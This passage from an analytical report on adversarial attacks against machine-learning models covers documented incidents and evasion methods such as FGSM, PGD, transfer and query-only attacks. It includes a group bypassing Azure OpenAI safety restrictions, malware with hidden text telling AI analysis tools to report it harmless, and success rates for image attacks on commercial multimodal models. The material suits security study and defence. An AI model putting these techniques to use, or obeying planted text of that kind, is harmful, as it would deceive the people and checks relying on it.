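Attackers can also get access that the owner never meant to give. In April 2020 a researcher got into the private code repository of Clearview AI, whose face-recognition tool police forces use. The repository had a password, but a faulty setting let anyone register an account. It contained working credentials, copies of the company's apps and keys to cloud storage holding about 70,000 video samples. Raff and colleagues count this as a potential source of white-box attacks and point out that ordinary security would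 have prevented the breach.

Such mistakes are common. According to MITRE, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software stores exposed on the internet in 2023. These held over 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download. About 70% of the stores also let outsiders change the contents, so an attacker could have replaced a model as well as studied it. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), which covers more than 1,200 organisations, describes AI systems running on default settings and access keys stored as plain text. Orca has an interest in reporting these problems because it sells protection against them, but its account fits the earlier findings.

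A company that ships its model to customers gives attackers unlimited time to study it. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber read Cylance's patents and talks, then switched on detailed logging in its antivirus product to see how it scored files. In the logs, they found a second model that could overrule the main one. They got this second model to approve malware by adding material from harmless files by hand. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model was one of the few workable defences, because Cylance could not stop customers from inspecting a product they had installed.

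Encrypting the model may not protect it, since the software has to decrypt it before running it. In 2025 researchers at the security company Skyld recovered several models from the Google Photos app for Android. Some were unencrypted, and the researchers captured others after the app had decrypted them.

Other products give attackers only part of the information they want. In 2019 researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of messages it processed. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them. The surrogate showed which words raised or lowered a score. Without seeing Proofpoint's parameters, the researchers used this to write malicious emails that got past the real filter. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the product had other defences that the researchers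 did not attack, but their source for this is Proofpoint's own response.

### What open-weight models change

An attacker has less to discover if the victim started from a public model. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned a third-party model on their own data, and 24.3% said they used no third-party models. But only 7.7% said that outsiders could get their model's parameters.

These answers are compatible, because the fine-tuned parameters can be private even when the base model's are public. An attacker who downloads the base model gets a good starting point for a surrogate. Some systems that their owners consider black-box are therefore grey-box to anyone who can identify the base model. The survey's access figures don't show these systems separately, and their number is uncertain because a third-party model need not be open-weight.

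When a company runs an open-weight model unchanged, attackers who identify the model have all its parameters and lack only the company's own instructions and filters.

Renting a closed model makes white-box access less likely, because the supplier keeps the parameters. Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with ChatGPT, so their figures don't cover companies that use nothing else. If renting closed models and using open-weight models have both become more common since 2023, the overall white-box share could have risen or fallen.

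Evidence from 2025 and 2026 confirms that companies use public models but includes no new figure for the percentage that do. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the model catalogues in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face, a large public model library. When a publisher had deleted its Hugging Face account, someone else could register the old name and put a different model at the same address. Unit 42 did this and got its own code to run inside both cloud services.

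In another test, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu hid backdoors in the templates that are distributed with open-weight models to format the text sent to them. The method worked on eighteen models without changing their parameters. Both tests show how an attacker could go beyond studying an open-weight model and control the victim's copy by publishing an altered version for the victim to download.

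### Eight cases from the nine-cell paper

Raff and colleagues checked their risk table against eight cases that others had described as real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. They left out cases that had no other detailed source or that relied on human effort alone.

| Case | Cell in the paper | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | White-box evasion | Security researchers |
| Face-recognition "hat" | White-box poisoning | Researchers |
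| Clearview leak | White-box poisoning | Security researchers |
| Speaker verification | White-box inversion | Researchers |
| Proofpoint filter | Grey-box evasion | Security researchers |
| Chinese tax office | Black-box evasion | Criminals |
| Translation services | Black-box inversion | Researchers |
| Google search results | Black-box inversion | Microsoft, according to Google |

Three of these cases are in the wrong cell. The "hat" carries a printed pattern that stops a system from recognising the wearer, which is evasion. The speaker attack is also evasion, because a sound played during speech makes a system accept an impostor. The Clearview leak could have led to poisoning, but there is no record that it did. With these corrections, white-box evasion has three cases, more than any other cell, and poisoning has none.

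Raff and colleagues give practical reasons to doubt the academic cases. The hat worked much less well on other face-recognition models and would draw attention to anyone wearing it. The speaker attack seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone. The researchers who copied a translation service covered one pair of languages, and copying all 100 or more languages on offer would take over 5,000 repetitions. That last objection assumes that the attacker wants every language, but a rival might want only English and German.

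The tax-office case is the only one with a clear criminal profit. Starting in 2018, two people in China bought face photographs and identity details on the black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with realistic movements such as blinking. Modified phones then sent these videos to the tax system in place of the camera image. The system accepted the two as the people in the photographs, and they collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices from a shell company. Raff and colleagues say the office could have prevented much of this by using fingerprints or, better still, by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

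MITRE added a similar fraud to ATLAS in October 2023. A man in the United States filed at least 180 false unemployment claims using stolen identities. He made fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in the selfie that ID.me, an identity-checking company, compared with the licence. Dozens of the claims succeeded and brought him at least $3.4 million. The method needed little equipment and no knowledge of the model, but he was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

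The rule against human-only attacks also excluded the attack on Microsoft's Tay chatbot. In March 2016, users of the forum 4chan coordinated a black-box poisoning attack by feeding Tay abusive language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they typed. Tay learned from its conversations and began to produce similar language unprompted, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Excluding this case makes sense in a study of attack algorithms, but the attack embarrassed Microsoft even though it didn't use one.

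Raff and colleagues found no examples of black-box poisoning and suggest this is because it is difficult. Their selection rules are at least part of the reason. Besides Tay, ATLAS lists a 2020 incident in which someone used an automatic tool to make many variants of one ransomware program and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples. Several security companies then began classifying the files as ransomware, although most of the files would not run. MITRE's entry cites no outside source, so Raff and colleagues' rule about sources would exclude it.

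### Malicious incidents in 2025 and 2026

By July 2026 ATLAS had 68 case studies. MITRE classes 18 of them as incidents and nearly all the others as exercises, in which researchers attack a system to test it. Eight of the incidents came to light in 2025 or 2026, and three of those were attacks on a model itself:

- A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used customers' exposed credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service. The group built tools to get round the service's safety restrictions, and users made sexual images of celebrities with them. Microsoft took legal action.
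- The Chinese companies that queried Claude were using its answers to train their own models.
- In June 2025 the security company Check Point found a malware prototype containing hidden text that told AI analysis tools to report it as harmless. The text did not fool the models that Check Point tested.

The other five incidents involved AI products but little attack on a model itself. Someone put files on Hugging Face that looked like models but ran malicious code when a user loaded them. Someone else added instructions to Amazon's coding assistant telling it to delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. A fake connector for the email service Postmark sent copies of users' emails to the connector's creator. In the fourth case, malware used a language model to generate its commands, and in the fifth, malware used an AI company's service to relay them.

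MITRE does not describe an attacker using the target model's parameters in any of the eight cases. That fits the view that criminals rarely carry out white-box attacks, but eight cases are too few to show how rare they are.

The catalogue's growth is no guide to the trend either. ATLAS had accepted 31 case studies by spring 2025 (Trend Micro) and 33 by that autumn (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). The total then doubled in less than a year. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single project with industry partners helped to add more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS moved to monthly updates. Some of the new entries also describe old events.

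### Why few recorded incidents is weak evidence

An attack enters the public record only if the victim notices it, someone discloses it and a cataloguer includes it. Suppose that 1,000 attacks succeed in a year, victims notice 10% of them, 5% of those become public and half of those reach a catalogue. The expected number of entries is:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A catalogue with two or three entries could therefore reflect a handful of attacks or thousands.

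Victims may easily miss an attack, because successful evasion looks like an ordinary model error. A company that discovers its model approved a fraudulent payment may have no reason to suspect that someone designed the payment to fool the model. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate their chance of noticing an attack on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged about 50 and varied widely, and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative.

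White-box attacks are probably the hardest to notice. An attacker with the model's parameters can prepare an input offline and submit it once, while an attacker with only query access may leave thousands of unusual requests in the logs. The record therefore probably undercounts white-box attacks, which Raff and colleagues rate as the rarest.

Victims also have little reason to publicise an attack. MITRE (2024) launched a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents, but it removes sensitive details and controls who receives the results, so a reported attack may never become public.

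Surveys do not fill the gap because they define incidents so differently. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15% of respondents reported a generative AI security incident in the past year, and biased output was among the common types. The figure in IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* is more than three times as high.

Evidence from people who investigate attacks is more useful. Researchers at Norton examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector and found web pages from 2022 on which attackers had altered company logos by hand. The changes fooled the model that compared logos, but other parts of the detector caught the pages. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates security breaches for its clients, says in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that AI-specific attacks such as model theft are rarely the most pressing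 problem. This supports Raff and colleagues better than a short list of public incidents does, because Mandiant also sees breaches that its clients never disclose. But Mandiant's evidence, like the list, leaves out attacks that nobody notices.

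## Evasion with full or partial knowledge of the model

A white-box attacker can calculate an evasion attack on the target model, while a grey-box attacker has to calculate it on a surrogate. The difference in their success depends largely on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

### The calculation

White-box evasion is an optimisation problem, which *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* writes as:

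maximise ℓ(y, x′, w) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

Here x′ is the altered version of input x, y is the correct label, w is the set of model parameters and ℓ is the loss. The attacker wants the highest loss that the distance limit ε allows. The last constraint keeps every feature between a lower and an upper bound, such as 0 and 255 for a pixel's brightness. To leave part of an image unchanged, the attacker can set both bounds to the existing values there.

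Some attacks look for the smallest change to an input that causes an error. Others maximise the loss, which pushes the input as far past that point as the limit on the size of the change allows. The attack may then still work if the attacker's copy of the model is imperfect.

For a small change, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

The change to feature i is δᵢ, and gᵢ is the gradient for that feature. If no feature may change by more than ε, each term is largest when the feature moves the full distance in the direction that raises the loss. The best attack is therefore:

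x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack. It needs only the sign of the loss gradient for each feature, meaning whether the loss goes up or down when that feature increases.

The attack depends on how the distance limit is defined. If it limits the total size of the changes, the attacker does best to change only the few features with the largest gradients. This suits malware, because adding a few features to a program is easier than slightly altering thousands.

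### A linear example

Suppose a linear model with 1,000 features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the input if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker's input scores 0.5. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.05.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so 1,000 changes lower it by 0.5. That puts the input exactly on the boundary, and slightly larger changes move it across.

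If the attacker picks the directions at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The score typically moves by about 0.0005 × √1,000 ≈ 0.016, and is as likely to rise as to fall. To move it by 0.5 this way, the attacker would have to change each feature by about 1.6, which is impossible if the features are pixel values between 0 and 1.

The informed attack works because many small changes add up. With 100 features instead of 1,000, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.05. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to notice can have a large combined effect.

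### Many small steps

One step is enough for a linear model because its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at first may later lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a feature outside the limit, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

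PGD can get stuck at a point where every small change lowers the loss, even though a better attack exists elsewhere, so attackers often run it from several starting points. The version in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* allows up to 1,000 steps but usually finishes after about a hundred. Each step requires a few calculations of the gradient or the loss, so attacking one input takes far less computation than training a model.

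### White-box success rates

Against an ordinary image classifier, PGD succeeds on nearly every image, and Raff and colleagues put the white-box success rate at 100%. Robust models resist the attack much better. Developers usually build them through adversarial training, attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered inputs.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the standard comparison of such models. It tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model on each of three sets of photographs, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 categories. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors.

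| Images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |

Adversarial training can cut the success rate of white-box attacks from nearly 100% to between 20% and 40%, provided that the attacker keeps changes to the input within the set limit. A real attacker who doesn't mind a visible change can exceed that limit.

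The leaderboard may understate what is now possible, because its newest model dates from 2024 and research has continued. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised the robust accuracy of one small CIFAR-10 model by about five points, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

Bunzel mainly wanted to measure that loss, which papers on robust models rarely report. The best ordinary ImageNet model has an accuracy of 91.0%, and the most robust one is 12.2 points less accurate. Part of the difference comes from the design of the models. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary model of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points. A company choosing between a robust and an ordinary model would still compare the robust one with the best ordinary one it could get.

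These figures can replace two assumptions in the break-even calculation by Raff and colleagues, who leave the accuracy loss unspecified and assume that every attack on a robust model fails. Suppose that a company can choose between the best ordinary and the best robust ImageNet model, and that white-box attacks always fool the ordinary one. Ignoring training costs, the robust model is worth having if attacks make up more than 16% of predictions when an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, 1.9% when it costs 10 times as much, or 0.2% when it costs 100 times as much. Few companies face attacks on 16% of their predictions, so the advice against robust models holds when the costs are equal, but it could easily be wrong when an attack costs 100 times as much.

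### Surrogates and transfer

A grey-box attacker runs PGD on a surrogate and submits the result to the target.

In the linear example, suppose the surrogate's weights have the right sign for 750 of the 1,000 features. The changes to those features lower the target's score by 750 × 0.0005 = 0.375, while the changes to the other 250 raise it by 0.125. The score falls by 0.25, half as much as with full knowledge. If a fraction c of the signs are right, the attack achieves 2c − 1 of the full effect. With 90% right, it achieves 80% of the effect, and with 50% right, the share expected from random guessing, it has no effect.

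Half the effect does not mean half the success rate. If the attacker can change each feature by 0.1 instead of 0.05, the surrogate is good enough to reach the boundary. If 0.05 is a firm limit, the outcome depends on how far the inputs are from the boundary to begin with:

| Scores before the attack | Success with full knowledge | Success with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| All below 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
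| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 25% |
| All between 0.25 and 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

The same surrogate can look perfect on one dataset and useless on another, which is one reason to distrust any single figure for grey-box success.

### What determines transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* extends this reasoning to other models. Using the straight-line approximation and measuring ε as ordinary straight-line distance, it gives the rise in the target's loss as:

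Δℓ ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. For a white-box attacker, the two gradients are the same, so cos θ is 1. In the linear example, the surrogate with 75% of the signs right has a cos θ of 0.5.

The size of the gradient depends only on the target model, so a model with large gradients is easy to attack using any reasonable surrogate. Complex models, which can fit their training data closely, tend to have larger gradients than simpler models of the same type. Developers can reduce complexity through regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training.

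The angle, or gradient alignment, depends on both models. It explains why one surrogate works better than another against the same target.

The other factor is how much the surrogate's loss for a given input would change if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a new sample of similar data. If it would change a lot, PGD may exploit a quirk of one training run that the target doesn't share. The loss varies less for simple surrogates, so attacks computed on them should transfer better.

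The experiments largely support this. In one, the researchers trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the target and a different 5,900 for the surrogate. They tested a simpler and a more complex version of each of six model types, including neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). The attacker sent no queries. Attacks built on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, but they needed larger, more visible changes to the images. The attack worked almost as well when the surrogate had only a fifth of its training images. The researchers concluded that an attacker could fool most of the classifiers with a small amount of similar data and almost no knowledge of the model.

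They repeated the test with Android malware, letting the attacker add up to 30 features to each malicious app but remove none, so that the app would keep working. The main findings held, except that random forests, which had been easy to fool on the digits, resisted the attack much better. On the digits, one tree relied on whether a single pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack that changes every pixel slightly will cross many such thresholds. The malware attack changed only a few features, which was rarely enough to affect most of the trees.

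The theory can help an attacker choose a surrogate, but it can't predict success exactly, because measuring the alignment requires the target's gradient. Later work agrees that a stable surrogate helps. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) looks for changes that keep working when the surrogate varies. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that robust models make better surrogates than ordinary ones. If so, publishing a robust model also gives attackers a better tool against other people's models.

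### When the attacker's data and categories differ

Researchers often train the surrogate and the target on the same dataset, but real attackers seldom have access to the target's training data. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tests transfer attacks in which the attacker's data and classes only partly match the victim's.

A hospital might use a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone seeking drugs can't query the model beforehand. They could train a surrogate model on pictures of faces, but medicine has several ways of classifying pain, so their categories might not match the hospital's. Malware authors have a similar problem, because antivirus companies differ in how they sort malware into families.

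The attacker in the study has only one chance to send altered images and sees no response, but has the advantage of a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model. Richards and colleagues gave each model half of the categories and half of the data, so they could vary the overlap between the two models without changing how much data either received. For each of four image datasets, they combined several levels of category overlap with several levels of data overlap and averaged the results over repeated runs.

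They expected more overlap to help the attacker. The table shows how each kind of overlap correlates with the attack's success, on a scale from −1 (one falls as the other rises) to 1 (the two rise together perfectly).

| Dataset | Shared categories | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

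Sharing more data made attacks on CIFAR-10 less successful, and sharing more categories did the same on CIFAR-100. Richards and colleagues could not explain the pattern. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the results also varied more between runs when the models had fewer categories in common.

This variation matters to an attacker who can run only one campaign. Suppose the attacker needs to fool the model at least 25% of the time to make a profit. If the expected rate is 30% but individual campaigns typically differ from it by 10 points, about three campaigns in ten will lose money.

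To reduce the uncertainty, Richards and colleagues developed a masked version of PGD. At each step, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's categories, calculates the change, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. This stops the attack from depending on a category that the victim's model might lack. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, masking almost eliminated the effect of category overlap, and the attack's success rate rose steadily with the amount of shared data. An attacker can therefore test the worst case, with few shared categories and no shared data, and treat the resulting success rate as a minimum.

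The masked experiments took about 3,700 GPU hours, but a real attacker would not need to test every combination. Training one CIFAR-100 model took 1.25 hours. For a small image classifier, collecting and labelling suitable pictures would probably cost the attacker more than the computing.

Adversarial training gave the victim less protection than expected. When both attacker and victim used it, the attack caused a smaller drop in accuracy, but the robust victims were less accurate before the attack. When the two sides had few categories in common, the robust victims' accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 points lower than that of ordinary models. Against this kind of attacker, a model's added robustness might therefore not make up for its lower initial accuracy, even if the model does well on RobustBench.

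### Checking the 33% figure

Raff and colleagues cite this study, which Edward Raff also co-wrote, when they state that grey-box attacks succeed at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. The 33% figure is slightly too low, because the attack on Mini-ImageNet succeeded 35% of the time when the models shared half of their categories and three quarters of their data.

The comparison with 100% is a bigger problem. Richards and colleagues define success as the victim's accuracy before the attack minus its accuracy afterwards. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy from 60% to 25%, they record a success of 35%, but the attack has fooled the model on 58% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. Even a perfect attack on that model would score only 60%. The 100% does not come from their experiments either, since they tested only transfer attacks, not white-box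 attacks on the victim.

The study's low figures are more striking because the surrogate had the right architecture and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is standard, that is almost 10 times the usual limit for CIFAR images.

However, the attacker used a single surrogate and mostly plain PGD. The one method Richards and colleagues tried for improving transfer helped only slightly, but attackers have since developed much better ones.

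Later papers support their complaint that standard tests overstate the attacker's success. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) lists well-known attacks that researchers tested on surrogate and target models that shared training data and labels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that testing with a single surrogate, a common practice, can also overestimate how well attacks transfer.

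Whether it is unrealistic to assume that the attacker and defender share data depends on the system. A hospital's pain records are private, but Raff and colleagues themselves point out that developers very often start from networks trained on the public ImageNet dataset, which makes part of the system easy to guess. Many systems that interpret images now share components this way.

### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

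A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. It usually has a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers called features, and a language model that uses those features to answer. Many developers use or adapt CLIP, an openly available encoder. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their encoders, but an attacker can guess that these encoders respond to images much as open ones do.

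The usual attack starts with two pictures, for example a dog and a car. The attacker alters the dog picture until several open encoders give it features close to those of the car, then submits it to the commercial model. If the attack works, the model describes a car although a person still sees a dog. Papers generally call this a black-box attack, although the attacker's guess about the commercial model's encoder makes it close to grey-box.

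*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on 11 commercial models. The tests used 1,000 pairs of pictures, five open surrogates and a limit of 16/255 per pixel, twice the usual limit for CIFAR images. Each model described both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if the score was at least 0.5.

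The table compares their method with two earlier ones on some of these models. M-Attack comes from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025).

| Target | M-Attack | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 45% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 72% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 32% | 61% |
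| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not tested | 71% | 81% |

The last three rows come from tests in August 2026, when the new method averaged 66.7% across five recent models. These results are more reliable than the 75.0% average on the six older commercial models, because Jia and colleagues had chosen some of the attack's settings by trying them on those six. An attacker without query access could not do that, so 75.0% may be too high for one.

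Even so, 66.7% is about twice the figure Raff and colleagues give for grey-box attacks. The task here is also harder in one respect, because the model's output has to be one the attacker chose, whereas Richards and colleagues counted any mistake as a success.

### One surrogate or several

Most of the difference seems to come from using several surrogates. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran their attack with three CLIP encoders as surrogates and then with only one. The success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash.

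*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) gives similar, though rounded and preliminary, figures for GPT-4o. Attacks computed on one surrogate model succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Using two surrogates raised this to 41%, and using four raised it only to 45%, so most of the gain came from adding the second.

This fits the earlier theory, because a change that fools several encoders is more likely to exploit something they have in common than a peculiarity of one encoder. It also suggests that the 33% ceiling is a reasonable guide for attackers with one surrogate but too low for those with several. Anyone can download several open encoders, so the additional knowledge is very easy to get.

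The choice of surrogate also affects whether an attack transfers. *VEAttack* (2025) computed attacks on the specialised encoders of two multimodal models and found that they rarely worked on other models. It attributes this to these encoders representing images very differently from general-purpose ones such as CLIP. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a weakness common to CLIP encoders that carries over to larger models built on them.

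### Is transfer becoming easier or harder?

Old attacks have become less effective against some companies' models. In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reported a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Yuan and colleagues ran the same attack on GPT-5.4 a year later, it succeeded 23.4% of the time. Part of the fall may come from differences in how the papers measured success.

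Claude models, by contrast, seem to have become more vulnerable. One version of the 2025 attack succeeded on 85% of images with GPT-4o but only 17% with Claude 3.5, whereas Yuan and colleagues report 49.2% for the original attack on Claude Opus 4.6. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which uses a different method, reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

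The differences probably depend on how closely each company's encoder resembles the open ones. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) measured this with models that have public encoders. Attacks computed on one CLIP model succeeded about 84% of the time on another CLIP model, but only 32% to 50% of the time on ALBEF. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that different encoders rely on different parts of the same image. A change concentrated on the parts one encoder relies on may hardly affect another.

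Companies can therefore make transfer harder by moving away from public encoders, but better attacks have so far more than offset this. On GPT-5.4, the success rate rises from 22% with the 2025 method to 67% with Jia and colleagues' newer one. On the three versions of GPT-5.6, the newer method's success rate is somewhat lower but still 56% to 61%, so these models may be harder to attack.

Having models reason before they answer has done little to protect them. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their attack on reasoning versions of three models, its success rate changed by less than three points in each case. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees, so the reasoning starts from false information.

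Filtering the image helps more, but most attacks still succeeded in a smaller test by Jia and colleagues. With 100 pairs of pictures, their attack worked 85.5% of the time without a defence. Compressing the picture as a JPEG reduced this to 80.3%, and smoothing it with a median filter reduced it to 60.5%. The best of the six defences, a model trained to remove the attacker's changes, reduced it to 58.7%. An attacker who expected one of these filters could also account for it when calculating the changes.

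### What partial knowledge is worth

An attacker who makes a model misdescribe an image benefits only through what the system does next. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* describes altered images that get AI agents to ignore a price limit.

Higher grey-box success also makes stealing the model's parameters less valuable. In the earlier example of an attack that would bring in $10,000, raising the chance of success from 33% to 100% was worth $6,700. If surrogates already give the attacker a 67% chance, stealing the parameters adds only $3,300. Fewer attackers would then have a reason to steal them, which supports the low white-box attack rate in the nine-cell table. However, the higher success rate makes the grey-box risk more serious.

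An average success rate of 67% leaves the attacker unsure about any particular image. Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it was nearly impossible to predict whether a given altered input would transfer to an unseen model, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025). This hardly matters if the attacker can retry without consequences, because at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 96% of the time. But if the first failure gets the attacker's account closed, the chance of success stays at 67%.

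## Evasion through queries alone

A surrogate only approximates the target, so an attacker who can query the target may do better by learning from its outputs. The number of queries needed depends on whether the target returns a confidence score for each possible label or only the predicted label. An attacker who sees no outputs has to compute the attack on a surrogate and hope that it transfers.

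### Attacks that use scores

To estimate a gradient from scores, the attacker sends an input, raises one feature by a small amount h, and sends the input again:

gᵢ ≈ (score with feature i raised by h − original score) / h

The method of finite differences queries the original input, then changes one feature at a time and queries again. The linear model in the preceding section has 1,000 features, so 1,001 queries recover every weight. The weights are the same for every input, so the attacker then has white-box knowledge and can attack any other input without further queries.

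An estimate of a neural network's gradient is accurate only near the input where it was made. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient takes 150,529 queries, and ten steps of PGD take about 1.5 million. Attacking another image would take as many queries again.

Attackers can succeed with far fewer queries because a rough estimate of the gradient is enough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for only the 20% to 30% of values with the largest gradients gave success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

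Neighbouring pixels often have gradients with the same sign, so an attacker can also save queries by changing a block of 16 × 16 pixels as if it were one feature. The image then has 588 blocks across its three colours, and the estimate takes 589 queries. However, Liu and colleagues found that the very largest gradients change sign almost from one pixel to the next, so changes within a block partly cancel out. An attacker can instead change all the pixels at random many times and average the results. Bhagoji, He and colleagues proposed ways to stop the number of queries from growing with the size of the image in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*.

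Square Attack uses no gradients. It covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then changes square patches at random positions and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested it on five standard image classifiers, with 100 images for each and up to 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack fooled four of the classifiers on every image and the fifth, ResNet-50, on 81%. SimBA, a simpler random search, succeeded on 43% to 85% of images, and Bandits, which estimates gradients, on 25% to 49%. Choosing one wrong label early and aiming for it raised Square Attack's success on ResNet-50 to 94%.

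The size of the permitted pixel change can matter more than the attack method. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks. When no pixel could change by more than 1/255, the best score-based attack succeeded 31% of the time. At a limit of 32/255, one method succeeded 79% of the time and all the others 100%.

The best score-based and label-based methods in that benchmark used a surrogate to guess the gradient and queries to correct the guess. This makes them partly grey-box under the stricter definitions. Zheng and colleagues also found that every method failed on some images, mainly because those images lay far from the boundary between categories. An attacker who can choose among many images therefore has better odds than the benchmark's averages.

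### Attacks that use only labels

A label changes only at the boundary between two categories, so a label-only attack finds the boundary and follows it. HopSkipJump starts with the original image and another that the model labels differently. It tests the midpoint between them, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Ten tests locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

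The attack then makes small random changes around that point and uses the labels to determine which changes cross the boundary. Averaging the results gives an estimate of the gradient. The attack steps in that direction, finds a boundary point closer to the original image, and repeats the process until the total change is small enough.

In the linear example, labels are almost as useful as scores. Once the attacker has an input that the model only just accepts, they can raise one feature and tell from the label whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. The attack needs only these signs, so about 1,010 queries are enough. Against a neural network, the attacker has to find the decision boundary again after every step, which takes many more queries.

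RayS, another label-only method, moves every pixel up or down by the same amount and reverses the direction for one block at a time. Liu and colleagues proved that, with enough queries, this approaches the result of the white-box FGSM attack. Their own method starts from a better guess, based on the patterns in the image and the patterns classifiers are most sensitive to. They tested it on 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier, counting any wrong label as a success. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255, which is about three times the ImageNet limit on RobustBench.

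| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
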